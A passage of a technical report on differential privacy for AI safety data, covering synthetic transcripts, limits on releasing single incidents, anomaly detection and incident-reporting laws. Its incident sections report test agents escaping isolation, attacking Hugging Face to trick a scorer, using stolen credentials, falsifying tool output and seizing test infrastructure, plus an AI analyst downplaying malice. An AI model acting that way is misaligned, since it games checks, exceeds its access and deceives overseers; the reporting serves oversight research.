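Sun and colleagues searched a large collection of public web text for exact copies of the records in their nine datasets. They found 9.5% of the patients' posts about side effects, even though researchers need permission to obtain that dataset. Datasets with more overlap also tended to produce more realistic synthetic text (a correlation of 0.76), so some published results may partly reflect the generator's earlier training on the same records. In a more controlled test, the researchers used a model with public training data and gradually increased the share of records it had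 already been trained on. Classifiers trained on the synthetic text improved by up to 3.4%. This effect is small, but exact matching misses paraphrases, so the true overlap may be larger.

The same problem affects the best recent result. Pang and colleagues used PubMed abstracts that were older than their diffusion models, so the models may have trained on them. They chose the 2026 conference reviews because those came out after the models, and their method looked much less impressive on the reviews.

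SynBench also includes an attack that tries to detect unusual records from the synthetic text. In a few narrow ranges of false-alarm rates, the attack did better than the stated ε should allow. Earlier exposure, which the guarantee doesn't cover, could explain this. But chance could explain it equally well, because each estimate uses about 100 synthetic datasets and some of the excesses depend on very few errors.

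A chatbot company would have to be especially careful that its "public" generator had not already trained on the private logs. King and colleagues found that six large developers appeared to train on users' chats by default, so a company that used its own latest model might be starting with one that had already learned from those logs. The fine-tuning could then have a small ε that was a poor measure of the total risk to those users. Yu and colleagues avoided this by choosing a LLaMA model whose training data ended before the conversations took place. A developer could do the same with an older model or one from another company, if it could confirm what the model had trained on.

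### What safety researchers could learn from the transcripts

Training a filter is the most promising use of synthetic transcripts, given the results for chatbot instructions and causes of death. But a developer that already knows which filter it wants should probably train it with DP-SGD on the real logs rather than on transcripts. In one of SynBench's tests, a classifier trained on synthetic posts was more vulnerable to attack than one trained on the private posts at the same ε. Transcripts make more sense when many outside groups want to build different tools, because all of them can use the same release without adding to the privacy loss. In either case, somebody should test the filter on real conversations before relying on it.

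Researchers could also use synthetic transcripts to get a sense of common patterns, such as the subjects people raise or the tone they take, and to try out an analysis before asking for access to the real data.

Recipients could not use synthetic transcripts to measure how often something happens. Pang and colleagues decided in advance how many reviews to generate for each score. If a developer did the same with harmful and harmless chats, the proportion of harmful ones in the release would reflect that decision. Yu and colleagues' filter restores realistic proportions, but only roughly and only for large clusters. A noisy count of the real conversations would be more accurate and use a smaller ε.

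Causes are even harder to study from synthetic transcripts. An auditor may want to know whether a software update made harmful replies more common, but a generator trained only on text has no information about which model version wrote each reply. Even if the developer labeled every transcript with the version, the generator might not learn how the version relates to the replies, particularly if few of them are harmful.

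The exact wording in a synthetic transcript is also unreliable. A trick for getting around a model's safeguards may depend on one odd phrase, and the generator is likely to replace it with something more typical. If the synthetic version fails when a tester tries it, the original may still work. An investigator could not quote a synthetic reply as something the chatbot had told a user.

None of the studies described here tested whether synthetic transcripts preserve rare harmful conversations. Çano and Habernal came closest by using Reddit posts about suicide, but they measured only the quality of the language, and the subject was not rare because the whole dataset was about mental health. A developer could test this by adding known harmful conversations to a million ordinary ones, with 1,000 examples of one problem, 100 of another and ten of a third, and then checking which problems appear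 in the synthetic transcripts. The problem that had only ten examples would probably not appear at any small ε, because the guarantee limits how much so few records can change the output.

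## Why a single incident cannot be released under the guarantee

Differential privacy at any small ε rules out showing an investigator what happened in one user's conversation. This follows from the definition of differential privacy, so a better generator or more careful accounting would not help.

### The proof

Suppose one user had a dangerous conversation with a chatbot last month, and nobody else had one like it. The company publishes something based on that month's data. Let S be the set of outputs that would reveal the incident to a reader, such as a table entry, a cluster title or a synthetic transcript. Let p be the probability that the output is in S.

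If the company deleted this user's data first, the month would contain no such incident, and any output in S would be a false alarm. Let q be the probability of a false alarm. The two datasets differ by one user, so the limit on guessing that Kairouz and colleagues proved equivalent to the definition applies:

p ≤ e^ε · q + δ.

With ε = 1, a false-alarm rate of 1% and a tiny δ, the probability p of reporting a real incident is at most 2.7%, so the company would miss at least 97 out of 100 such incidents. An investigator could not rely on the few reports that did appear, either. If such incidents happen in one month out of 100, a report raises the chance that one happened this month from 1% to at most 2.7%.

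Tolerating more false alarms doesn't solve the problem. To report 90% of real incidents at ε = 1, a company would have to raise false alarms in at least 73% of the months without an incident.

These figures apply to a yes-or-no report. An investigator usually wants the user's words, and a procedure run without that user's data has practically no chance of producing the same 20-word sentence. With q at zero, p can be at most δ. If δ is one in a million, the company can have at most a one-in-a-million chance of publishing the sentence.

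### How many people an incident has to affect

If the same thing happened to k users, group privacy replaces ε with kε. With δ at zero,

p ≤ e^(kε) · q.

To report the incident 90% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate, a company needs e^(kε) to be at least 90, where k is the number of users involved. So kε must be at least ln 90, or about 4.5, which requires at least five users at ε = 1, three at ε = 2 and 45 at ε = 0.1.

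These lower bounds apply to every procedure, and procedures used in practice usually need more users. Suppose the company counts the affected users, adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε, and raises an alarm when the noisy count exceeds a threshold. To keep false alarms at 1%, the threshold has to be ln(50)/ε. For the noisy count to exceed the threshold 90% of the time, the true count has to be ln(5)/ε above it, which makes about 5.5/ε affected users in total.

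| ε per user | Fewest users, any procedure | Fewest users, Laplace count | Laplace count, false alarms at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45 | 56 | 102 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 12 | 21 |
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The last column matters to a company that watches for many harms at once, because with 200 kinds of incident and a 1% false-alarm rate for each, it would average two false alarms a month. Gaussian noise further raises the number of users required. At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, the noise would have a standard deviation of 5.4 and require about 20 users even with 1% false alarms. These figures assume that the classifier recognises every case and that somebody listed the harm in advance, since a new category has to pass its own threshold.

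A company that protects individual messages instead of users can sometimes report one person's incident. At ε = 2 per message, three messages about the same incident have a combined ε of 6, which is enough to exceed 4.5. But reporting the incident is possible only because the user has so little protection.

### Measuring a known harm

The limit affects three safety tasks very differently: measuring a known harm, discovering an unknown pattern and reconstructing one case.

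Measuring a known harm is the easiest task, and it includes comparing groups, such as checking whether users of a new model version receive more harmful replies than users of the old one. *Differentially Private Confidence Intervals for Relative Risk and Odds Ratio* (Shoham and Ligett, 2026) tests such comparisons on medical data. It adds Laplace noise to the number of events in each of two groups, then calculates the odds ratio, which is the odds of an event in one group divided by the odds in the other.

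One dataset came from a trial of aspirin, in which 104 of 11,037 people taking aspirin had a heart attack, compared with 189 of 11,034 taking a placebo. The odds ratio was 0.546, and the noise added for privacy at ε = 1 widened its 95% confidence interval only slightly, from 0.265 to 0.274.

In a much smaller trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, four of 55 treated patients died, as did 14 of the 52 others. The interval for the odds ratio was already 14 wide without privacy. Its average width grew to 44 at ε = 2 and to about 1,100 at ε = 1, because noise could push the count of four deaths close to zero.

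The variance formula explains the difference. Let X and Y be the event counts in two large groups where the event is rare. The variance of the logarithm of the relative risk is then approximately

1/X + 1/Y + (2/ε²) · (1/X² + 1/Y²).

The first two terms come from sampling error and the rest from the noise. If 400 users of one model version and 800 of another received a harmful reply, noise at ε = 1 would widen the interval by about 0.2%. With four and eight users, the noise would widen the interval by about 19%, and the formula would be unreliable.

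Shoham and Ligett conclude that differential privacy does the most damage where the statistics were already weak. That is reassuring for comparisons but not for incidents, because one authentic transcript can prove, without any statistics, that a safeguard failed. The noise added for privacy would destroy that proof.

Even comparisons can be unreliable when the noise is large enough. *An empirical assessment of differential privacy in real-world observational data* studied asthma attacks using the health records of volunteers in UK Biobank. When ε was below about 0.69, the odds ratios changed noticeably from one random draw of noise to the next. A developer could therefore repeat the draw until it gave a favourable result. Fixing the random seed in advance would prevent this, but the seed has to stay secret because anyone who knew it could subtract the noise.

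### Discovering an unknown pattern

Auditors often don't know which combination of model version, language, topic and age group has a problem. They can ask for a count in every combination, but the review *Anonymization* points out that the number of counts grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics give about a million combinations. Each user falls into only one, so the noise in each count stays small, but across a million empty combinations the largest noise at ε = 1 would typically be about 13. A problem that affected 100 people would therefore be obvious, but one that affected ten would be hard to distinguish from noise.

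So researchers can still discover a pattern within this limit if it affects at least dozens of people and the available categories can describe it. Free text is harder to describe, and Urania lost 92% of the topics at its strictest setting. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* similarly concludes that in genetics, the noise limits differential privacy to strong signals that researchers already understand well.

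Drug regulators have a similar problem. They collect reports of suspected side effects and look for a drug and a reaction that occur together more often than expected. They may investigate after as few as three reports. At ε = 1, noise would usually turn a true count of three into a number between zero and six, and the noise would need to be larger if one patient could appear in several reports.

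Lin, Yang and Wang (2016), in *Privacy preserving data anonymization of spontaneous ADE reporting system dataset*, say that rare events and repeated records about the same person make reports of adverse drug events difficult to anonymise. Their method barely changed the strength of selected warning signals in US data, but it was not differentially private, so the result does not show whether a signal from three reports would survive the noise that differential privacy adds. Wu (2022), in *Anonymizing Periodical Releases of SRS Data by Fusing Differential Privacy*, later brought differential privacy into this line of work.

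Some designs hide rare events on purpose. *AlignDP* (2025), a scheme for language model usage data, hides events that are rarer than a threshold and adds noise to the rest. This makes sense for protecting people with unusual conversations, but it would also hide the events an incident team most needs to see.

### Reconstructing one case

Reconstruction requires identifying one record and showing what is in it. Research on anomaly detection has tested the identification step. *Differentially Private Analysis of Outliers* (2015) called outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks". Instead of identifying individual outliers, it counted them or looked for parts of the data that contained many of them, which are versions of measurement and discovery.

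Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019), in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies*, proved how badly a differentially private procedure must do when it says whether a particular record is present and anomalous. Suppose the correct answer is "yes", and removing the record changes it to "no". If the error rate is at most x in both cases, the hit rate is at least 1 − x and the false-alarm rate is at most x. The limit then requires 1 − x ≤ e^ε · x, or

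x ≥ 1/(1 + e^ε).

At ε = 1, the procedure must be wrong at least 27% of the time in one of the two cases. At ε = 0.1, that minimum rises to 47.5%, close to the 50% error rate of a coin toss.

The researchers then tested five datasets, ranging from 3,772 thyroid records to 284,807 credit-card transactions. They called a record anomalous if it had too few similar records, and used a procedure they had proved was the best possible under differential privacy. At ε = 0.1, the procedure found 52.5% of the true anomalies in every dataset.

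The same procedure did well on normal records, especially in the larger datasets. An ordinary transaction has many others like it, so removing one doesn't change the answer. The procedure also did better on the few anomalies that had identical copies in the data, as the calculation for k users predicts. An isolated record is the hardest to identify, and a serious incident may well be isolated. This test required only a yes or no about one record, but an investigator who also needs the order of messages, the warnings and the replies needs far more information about the same user.

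### Small groups can lose accuracy too

The limit loosens quickly as a group grows. For 1,000 users at ε = 1, kε is 1,000, which rules out almost nothing. Yet models trained under differential privacy often perform poorly for minority groups. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) notes that group-privacy bounds are too weak to explain this. The poor performance comes from how the training works, so it may be avoidable, unlike the loss of a single incident.

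DP-SGD caps the size of each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. If a batch of 1,000 examples contains ten from a minority group, their gradients add up to at most ten times the cap, while the other 990 can add up to as much as 990 times the cap. The same noise is therefore more likely to obscure the minority's contribution. The cap can also remove more from the minority's examples, because a model tends to make larger errors on groups with fewer training examples, and larger errors tend to produce larger gradients.

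Researchers first reported the problem on earlier generations of models. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed it in 2019, and studies in 2020 found that even slight imbalances between groups or loose privacy guarantees could produce it. A 2023 study found that developers can avoid it by choosing training settings specifically for differential privacy.

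Newer work has not settled how serious the problem is. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) found that private training preserved accuracy for majority groups but reduced it to nearly zero for some small subgroups. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) explains this theoretically by showing that groups with larger gradients lose more to the cap, so the model learns their features less well. But *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?* (2026) argues that privacy can harm or help fairness, depending on the data.

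Synthetic data gives similarly mixed results. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) found that fitting a separate model to each group reduced unfairness when differential privacy was not used, but disadvantaged the minority when privacy protection was strong. With one simpler method, differential privacy had no visible effect, probably because the method's approximations already caused larger errors.

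A filter trained on private logs could therefore recognise self-harm in English but miss it in a language that few users speak, while its average accuracy looked good. An auditor should ask for the error rate in each language. These rates are measurements, so the company can publish them under differential privacy if each language has enough cases. The company could also try the training method in *Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, which stops the cap from falling so low that it suppresses minority examples. This method improved accuracy for the worst-served groups.

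### Weaker protection for unusual records

Asif and colleagues proposed a relaxed definition called sensitive privacy. A record keeps the full guarantee if it is normal, or if adding or removing a few other records would make it normal. The more unusual any other record is, the less protection it has.

At ε = 0.1, this raised the share of anomalies found in the credit-card data from 52.5% to 99.7%. In the small thyroid dataset, it found 90% of the anomalies, but only 31% of the records it flagged were real. Even with a weaker guarantee, the method needs a lot of ordinary data to identify what is unusual.

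People with unusual records lose protection under this approach. In fraud detection, many of them will be suspects, and the researchers point out that European law allows people to lose some privacy over illegal activity. With chatbots, the most unusual conversation may belong to a victim, or to someone with a rare disease who had no incident. Users also cannot know in advance how much protection they will have, because it depends on what everyone else types.

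*Identifying Anomalies while Preserving Privacy* (Asif, Vaidya and Papakonstantinou, 2021) compares several other relaxed definitions. One-sided privacy can let an attacker work out whether a protected record is present. Tailored privacy gives outliers more protection than other people, which makes them even harder to find. *DPOAD* (2022) protects a chosen percentage of the data, so the remaining people bear the loss of privacy.

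*Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) divides people into a protected group and a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with an infectious disease. An authority starts with one known target and investigates that person's contacts, then the contacts of any new targets it finds. When there are no contacts left to investigate, it scores everyone else by how closely they are connected to the known targets, adds noise to the scores, and investigates the people with the highest noisy scores. Each search for a new cluster of targets uses some of the privacy budget, but identifying more targets within a cluster does not.

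The researchers tested this on a network of 235,710 film actors, with artificially chosen targets. When most targets belonged to one large cluster, the private search found almost as many as the non-private search. On average, a protected person's data could raise the probability of any outcome by only about 17%. When the targets were scattered in small clusters, both searches found few of them.

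This method might suit a network of accounts that coordinate their misuse, but an isolated incident has no connections to follow. Targets also get no protection. For protected people, the guarantee limits only what the published list of targets reveals about their connections. The authority may still investigate them before deciding that they are not targets, and ε does not measure that harm.

### Consent and a larger ε

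A company can publish one user's conversation outside the guarantee if that user consents, and keep everyone else's data under it. This seems the fairest of these solutions, because the user gives up protection knowingly. But the conversation may also describe a sister's illness or a colleague's behaviour, and those people lose protection without agreeing to it. A user who has died cannot consent, and relatives may disagree about what the user would have wanted. Relying on consent also biases the set of published cases, because the people who refuse may have had the most embarrassing or harmful conversations.

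A company could instead use a larger ε for cases that its classifier flags. Reporting one user's incident 90% of the time with a 1% false alarm rate requires an ε of at least 4.5. Reproducing the user's words requires a much larger ε. If a procedure without the user's data had a 1-in-30 chance of choosing each word correctly, publishing a particular 20-word sentence 90% of the time would require an ε of at least 68, which is no more private than publishing the transcript.

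The privacy loss would also affect users who are not real cases. Nobody knows in advance whom the classifier will flag, so the company can honestly promise every user only the larger ε. If the behaviour is rare, most of the flags would be false alarms.

Even a large published ε does not guarantee that a single case will be detectable. The US Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, with a δ of one in ten billion. Taken alone, those numbers would allow an observer to detect one person's presence almost every time. In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) used the more precise guarantee behind those numbers and found that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, it is equivalent to an ε of about 4.25. At that rate, an observer could detect the person's presence at most 70% of the time. An auditor who sees no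 sign of an incident in a release therefore cannot conclude from its large ε that none occurred.

### A private alert followed by human review

A company could also publish only an alarm under differential privacy and let authorised people investigate it. Suppose a regulator receives a noisy monthly count of users who got instructions for self-harm. If the count exceeds a threshold, the regulator can demand to see the conversations behind it. *A Framework of Privacy Preserving Anomaly Detection* similarly aims to let an authority detect hostile users while honest ones stay hidden.

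Everyone whose conversation the reviewers open loses protection from those reviewers, including people the classifier flagged by mistake and sometimes people whose conversations only led to a false alarm. All other users keep the full guarantee for the alarm. This seems a reasonable exchange when a harm affects many people, because the regulator can use the alarm to judge when it has grounds to read private text.

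An alarm based on a noisy count at ε = 1 would almost never go off for a single incident, because it needs about six affected users. Staff who already have lawful access to the conversations can use exact counts and notice one case. If they pass the transcript to a regulator, that disclosure is outside the differential privacy guarantee, and the user's protection depends on who may read the transcript and how they may use it.

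A visible response can also reveal an incident. Kearns and colleagues assume that outsiders may see any action an authority takes, so their definition covers the action as well as the list. If a company withdraws a model because of one conversation, the withdrawal counts as an output, and it would have been very unlikely without that user's data. If a strict user-level guarantee covered all its visible actions, the company could hardly ever respond to a single death.

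## Incident logs and red-team transcripts

Some incident logs contain little text written by users. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents wrote most of the text in the logs of the incident. A developer has to work out whose information is in such a log before deciding how to share it.

| Whose information | Example | What usually suits it |
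|---|---|---|
| A user who came to harm | The conversation before a suicide | Controlled access, or the user's consent |
| A tester | Attempts to get a model to explain how to make a weapon | Consent, and a number instead of a name |
| An outsider | Another company's private files, copied into an agent's log | Redaction, or that company's permission |
| Nobody outside the developer | An agent's reasoning during a test | No privacy protection needed |

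One incident log can contain several kinds of sensitive information. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the log may hold the customer's instructions, the names of people mentioned in the files, and messages from the staff who responded. An editor can treat each passage differently, but differential privacy applies the same protection to everything in a record, however the company defines a record. At a small ε, it hides nearly everything specific to that record.

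### Trade secrets and dangerous instructions

Developers also withhold records for reasons unrelated to personal data. In November 2026 the non-profit METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its findings on how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR said that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

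Adding noise would not have solved this problem, because differential privacy does not hide facts about a company. If, for example, the secret was that a new training method had halved the cost of a model, Anthropic could protect it only by leaving it out.

METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much of the argument they have to take on trust. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) has a similar rule for the safety documents that developers must publish. A developer that redacts one has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the original for five years.

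Differential privacy is also poorly suited to handling dangerous instructions. If 200 testers use the same trick to get a model to describe how to make a poison, and only one finds a better trick, a differentially private summary could reveal the common trick but would almost certainly omit the better one. This suits neither the developer, which wants to keep both tricks from the public, nor researchers building defences, who want to see them.

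A developer can instead publish the attack after fixing the weakness. This works less well if the attack also succeeds against other companies' models, since those companies may need longer to fix theirs. The developer can also show them the attack privately before publishing it.

### What investigators received after the Hugging Face break-in

During a cybersecurity test, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI did not realise its own agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack peaked, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

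OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how the agents had behaved. Ryan Greenblatt, Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk did the study, which METR published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI let them talk to its staff and gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each covering one agent's run. The transcripts included the agent's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts (Greenblatt et al., 2026). The technology company noze adds in its summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, that they also received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

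The transcripts alone contained about as much text as 10,000 novels, according to Albergotti's *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (2026). The three investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI had planned for two days, but invited them back twice to examine more data and run more experiments because the earlier datasets had gaps.

The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI supplied AI services worth about $400,000 for the analysis. OpenAI had the right to redact non-public information. According to the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions "except where explicitly noted".

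### What OpenAI left out of the investigation

The limits on what the investigators could study probably mattered more than the redactions. Nearly all their data came from 7 to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Greenblatt lists other questions the agreement excluded, such as how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the attackers got, and whether the company's planned remedies were adequate.

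The investigators also could not run the model behind roughly 95% of the activity. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and told them that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators could read what the model had written but could not change its instructions to see whether it behaved differently.

Almost none of these restrictions seem to have been about personal data. One small exception is in a passage that readers quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. An agent's reasoning mentions a particular Hugging Face account, and the published version omits the account's name. Readers lose very little without the name, since they can still follow what the agent thought and did.

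Some people in that discussion argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI chose the scope, held redaction rights and could refuse to invite the investigators back. Others replied that it was much better than having only OpenAI's own account. The objection about scope seems the strongest, because the investigators could tell readers about important redactions but could not check events they were not allowed to study. According to noze, OpenAI's own report describes agents taking over part of its testing infrastructure on 19 July, and no outsider has investigated that episode.

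### Conclusions that depended on reading the transcripts

The investigators found that the agents most often joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how an automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers to their test, but mistakenly believed that the scorer would reject an answer obtained by cheating. Many people first thought that the agents had attacked to steal the answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, published soon after OpenAI disclosed the attack, gives this earlier explanation.

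The number of agents that took part would fit either explanation. The investigators could distinguish the two explanations only because the agents had written down their reasons. The difference matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop agents that already have them.

The transcripts also helped show whether the agents were trying to deceive people. Greenblatt reports that they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even though they worked hard to deceive the scorer. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task, and at least one agent decided the activity was malicious and refused to take part.

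In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) admits to having had a "fundamentally incorrect" idea of the incident after reading OpenAI's first public statement, before the investigation. Cotra had supposed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several helpers, and did not expect that hundreds of separate agents had organised themselves into teams. A regulator who received only a short statement could easily make the same mistake.

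However, the records were not fully reliable, because agents had deliberately falsified some of their tools' output in more than 7% of the transcripts. Greenblatt says the falsifications they saw were all easy to notice, but they could have missed subtler ones. A developer should therefore store incident logs where the model under investigation cannot alter them.

Three people could not read 10,000 novels' worth of text in six days, so they had AI models do much of the reading. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack. In one case Albergotti describes, an agent used stolen credentials and a misleading description to submit malicious code, and the AI analyst failed to make clear that this was malicious. A second AI analyst then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

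The investigators could catch this because they had the original transcript. With only AI-written descriptions of groups of transcripts, as in Anthropic Insights, they would probably have had to accept the charitable version. Even with the transcript, they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them elsewhere.

Differential privacy would have added little here. No person's privacy depended on whether a particular agent joined the attack, so OpenAI could publish the exact number of attackers. If OpenAI had protected each agent at ε = 1, the published number would still have been accurate enough, usually within three of 700. The sensitive material was private database records belonging to Hugging Face and its users, which the agents had copied and shared on the message board.

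Redaction suits that material fairly well. Most of the sentences in these transcripts describe a cybersecurity test, so once an editor has removed the copied records and account names, much less should remain that could identify anyone. The investigators could explain why the agents sought a person's database record without publishing it. Redaction works badly on interviews and personal chats because the ordinary sentences describe someone's life.

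### Published collections of red-team transcripts

In 2022 Anthropic published 38,961 conversations in which 324 crowdworkers had tried to get its models to say harmful things. The company recruited the workers through the online job markets Mechanical Turk and Upwork, warned them that the conversations could be upsetting, and encouraged them to choose subjects they felt able to handle. The published files identify each worker only by an arbitrary number.

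A larger collection, LLMail-Inject, came out in 2025. Microsoft and several universities had invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant by sending it messages with hidden instructions. The organisers published 208,095 different attacks from 839 participants. They had created the inbox for the contest, so no one attacked real email.

In both cases the attacks came from people who knew they were testing a model. A company can ask testers for permission before they type anything and tell them not to use real names or stories from their own lives, but it cannot do this for somebody who turns to a chatbot during a crisis. It can also ask a tester to read a transcript before publication, which would be impractical for a million ordinary users.

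For red-team transcripts, getting testers' consent to publication is better than adding noise. Anthropic's crowdworkers averaged about 120 conversations each, so a guarantee of ε = 1 per conversation would become ε = 120 for a typical worker. Protecting each worker at ε = 1 would preserve very little of any one person's attacks. Researchers who want to build defences need the exact wording, because a small change can stop an attack from working. If the testers have agreed to publication, there is no benefit in losing that detail.

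Red-team transcripts can contain information about people who have not agreed to share it. Testers sometimes try to make a model reveal a real person's address, and if the reply contains one, an editor has to remove it. The editor should probably remove a false address too, since a stranger may live there.

Giving each tester a permanent number also creates some risk, because it shows which conversations came from the same person and so gives anyone trying to identify them more writing to compare. Removing the numbers would reduce this risk, but researchers could no longer tell whether 1,000 attacks came from 1,000 people or from one. A company that keeps the numbers should explain the risk to its testers when it asks for permission.

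Some testers need more protection than differential privacy's numerical guarantee can give. A biologist who tests whether a model helps with weapons may be one of only a few people with the relevant expertise. The questions may identify the biologist and may also teach readers something dangerous. The company can publish how many attempts succeeded and show the transcripts only to approved researchers. Anthropic made a similar choice in its 2026 pilot when it withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards.

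### What reporting laws require

Several governments now require developers to report serious incidents. The two American laws in the table are very similar, partly because New York changed its law to bring it closer to California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, notes that the shorter deadline is one remaining difference. New York's reporting rules, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), take effect on 1 January 2027.

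| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act, Article 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt from the public records law | Authorities must protect confidential information |
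| Anonymised summary | Yearly, from 2027 | Yearly, from 2028 | Article 55 requires none |

Both American laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the developer must then tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The EU's Article 55 covers only general-purpose models that pose what the law calls systemic risk. Illinois has taken a different approach with SB 315, which will require large developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

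The American incident reports need not contain much. Each state's form requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Neither law requires transcripts at this stage. This keeps most personal data out of the government's files, but a regulator could not have learned from such a short description why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

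California's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. It covers the following:

- theft of or tampering with a model that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test meant to provoke it.

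A suicide after a conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify unless someone could show that the developer had lost control of the model. An investigator would have to get that conversation another way, such as through a court.

The Hugging Face attack is harder to classify. It caused no reported deaths or injuries, so the deception category seems the most relevant. The agents altered records, but mostly to fool a scorer, and they rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Lawyers would have to decide whether that counts as deceiving the developer, and they could hardly begin to do so without seeing the agents' reasoning.

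Both states require agencies to send the governor and the legislature, or its leading members, a yearly report containing "anonymized and aggregated information" about incidents. These provisions do not expressly require the agencies to publish the report. The report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

Neither reporting provision mentions differential privacy or defines "anonymized", which could apply to a person harmed in an incident, the developer that reported it, or both. If it includes developers, removing their names may not be enough. Readers would recognise the entry for one attack by hundreds of agents on a company that hosts AI models even without a name.

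The two states' summaries may also count different incidents. Each state can allow developers to report under an equivalent federal rule instead. New York would still require copies of those reports, but California would not. California's total could therefore fall simply because more developers had started reporting to the federal government.

### Adding noise to twelve reports

Suppose an agency receives 12 reports in a year from five developers, who filed 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1. The agency publishes the total with Laplace noise at ε = 1.

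If each report is one record, the sensitivity is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published total would be between 9 and 15 about 95% of the time.

This limits what the total reveals about any single report, and therefore about a person who appears in only one. The developer that filed five reports gets much weaker protection, because the guarantee for all five together is ε = 5.

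To protect a whole developer, the agency first has to limit how many reports it counts from each one. With a limit of five, the sensitivity and the noise scale are both 5, and the standard deviation of the noise is about 7.1. The published total would now usually be between −3 and 27.

| What counts as one record | Standard deviation of the noise | Usual range for a true total of 12 |
|---|---|---|
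| A report | 1.4 | 9 to 15 |
| A developer with up to five reports | 7.1 | −3 to 27 |

The chance of a negative total is ½ · e^(−12/5), or about 4.5%. If the agency replaced negative totals with zero, it would sometimes tell the legislature there were no incidents in a year that had 12.

Comparisons between years would be even less reliable. If the number of reports doubled to 24, the noise in the difference between the two totals would have a standard deviation of 10, so the apparent change would usually be between a fall of about 9 and a rise of about 33. Limiting each developer to fewer reports would reduce the noise but undercount incidents at whichever developer had the most.

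Legislators will probably want more detail than a total. Suppose the agency sorts the reports into California's four kinds of incident and finds six, three, two and one. If each report belongs to only one kind, the agency can publish all four counts at ε = 1 per report. Each count would still usually be off by up to three, so a count of one could be published as zero or four. Protecting each developer, rather than each report, would add enough noise to make all four counts useless.

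The agency could instead publish the number of developers that had filed at least one report. One developer can change this count by only 1, so the noise falls back to 1.4. But the true count is five, and the published count would usually lie between two and eight. The legislature would learn very little from that range in an industry with few large developers.

If an incident appeared in both states' summaries, the noise would also protect it less. With ε = 1 in each, its total privacy loss would be ε = 2, and anyone could average the two figures to remove some of the noise. The agencies could avoid this by agreeing on one noisy figure for the incidents they both counted.

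With so few reports, the agency should probably publish the exact total. A total of 12 does not identify anyone who was hurt. A developer that knew about the other 11 reports could work out that a rival had filed the last one, but a law meant to make developers more accountable seems to have little reason to hide that. Any descriptions published with the numbers pose a larger risk to individuals. An experienced editor could write them in general terms, and ask the people involved before including a recognisable case.

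Differential privacy would become more useful if governments also collected reports of less serious incidents. With 1,200 reports and the same limit of five per developer, the total would still usually be within 15 of the true number, or just over 1%.

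## Private logging and controlled access for auditors

Central DP, the usual form of differential privacy, protects only what a company publishes, and the company still holds everyone's readable data. Under local DP, each user's device adds noise to their data before sending it, so the company cannot be sure that the data it receives from any one person is true.

### The cost of adding noise on the device

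Suppose a company asks n phones whether their owners discussed suicide with a chatbot this month. Each phone sends the true answer with probability

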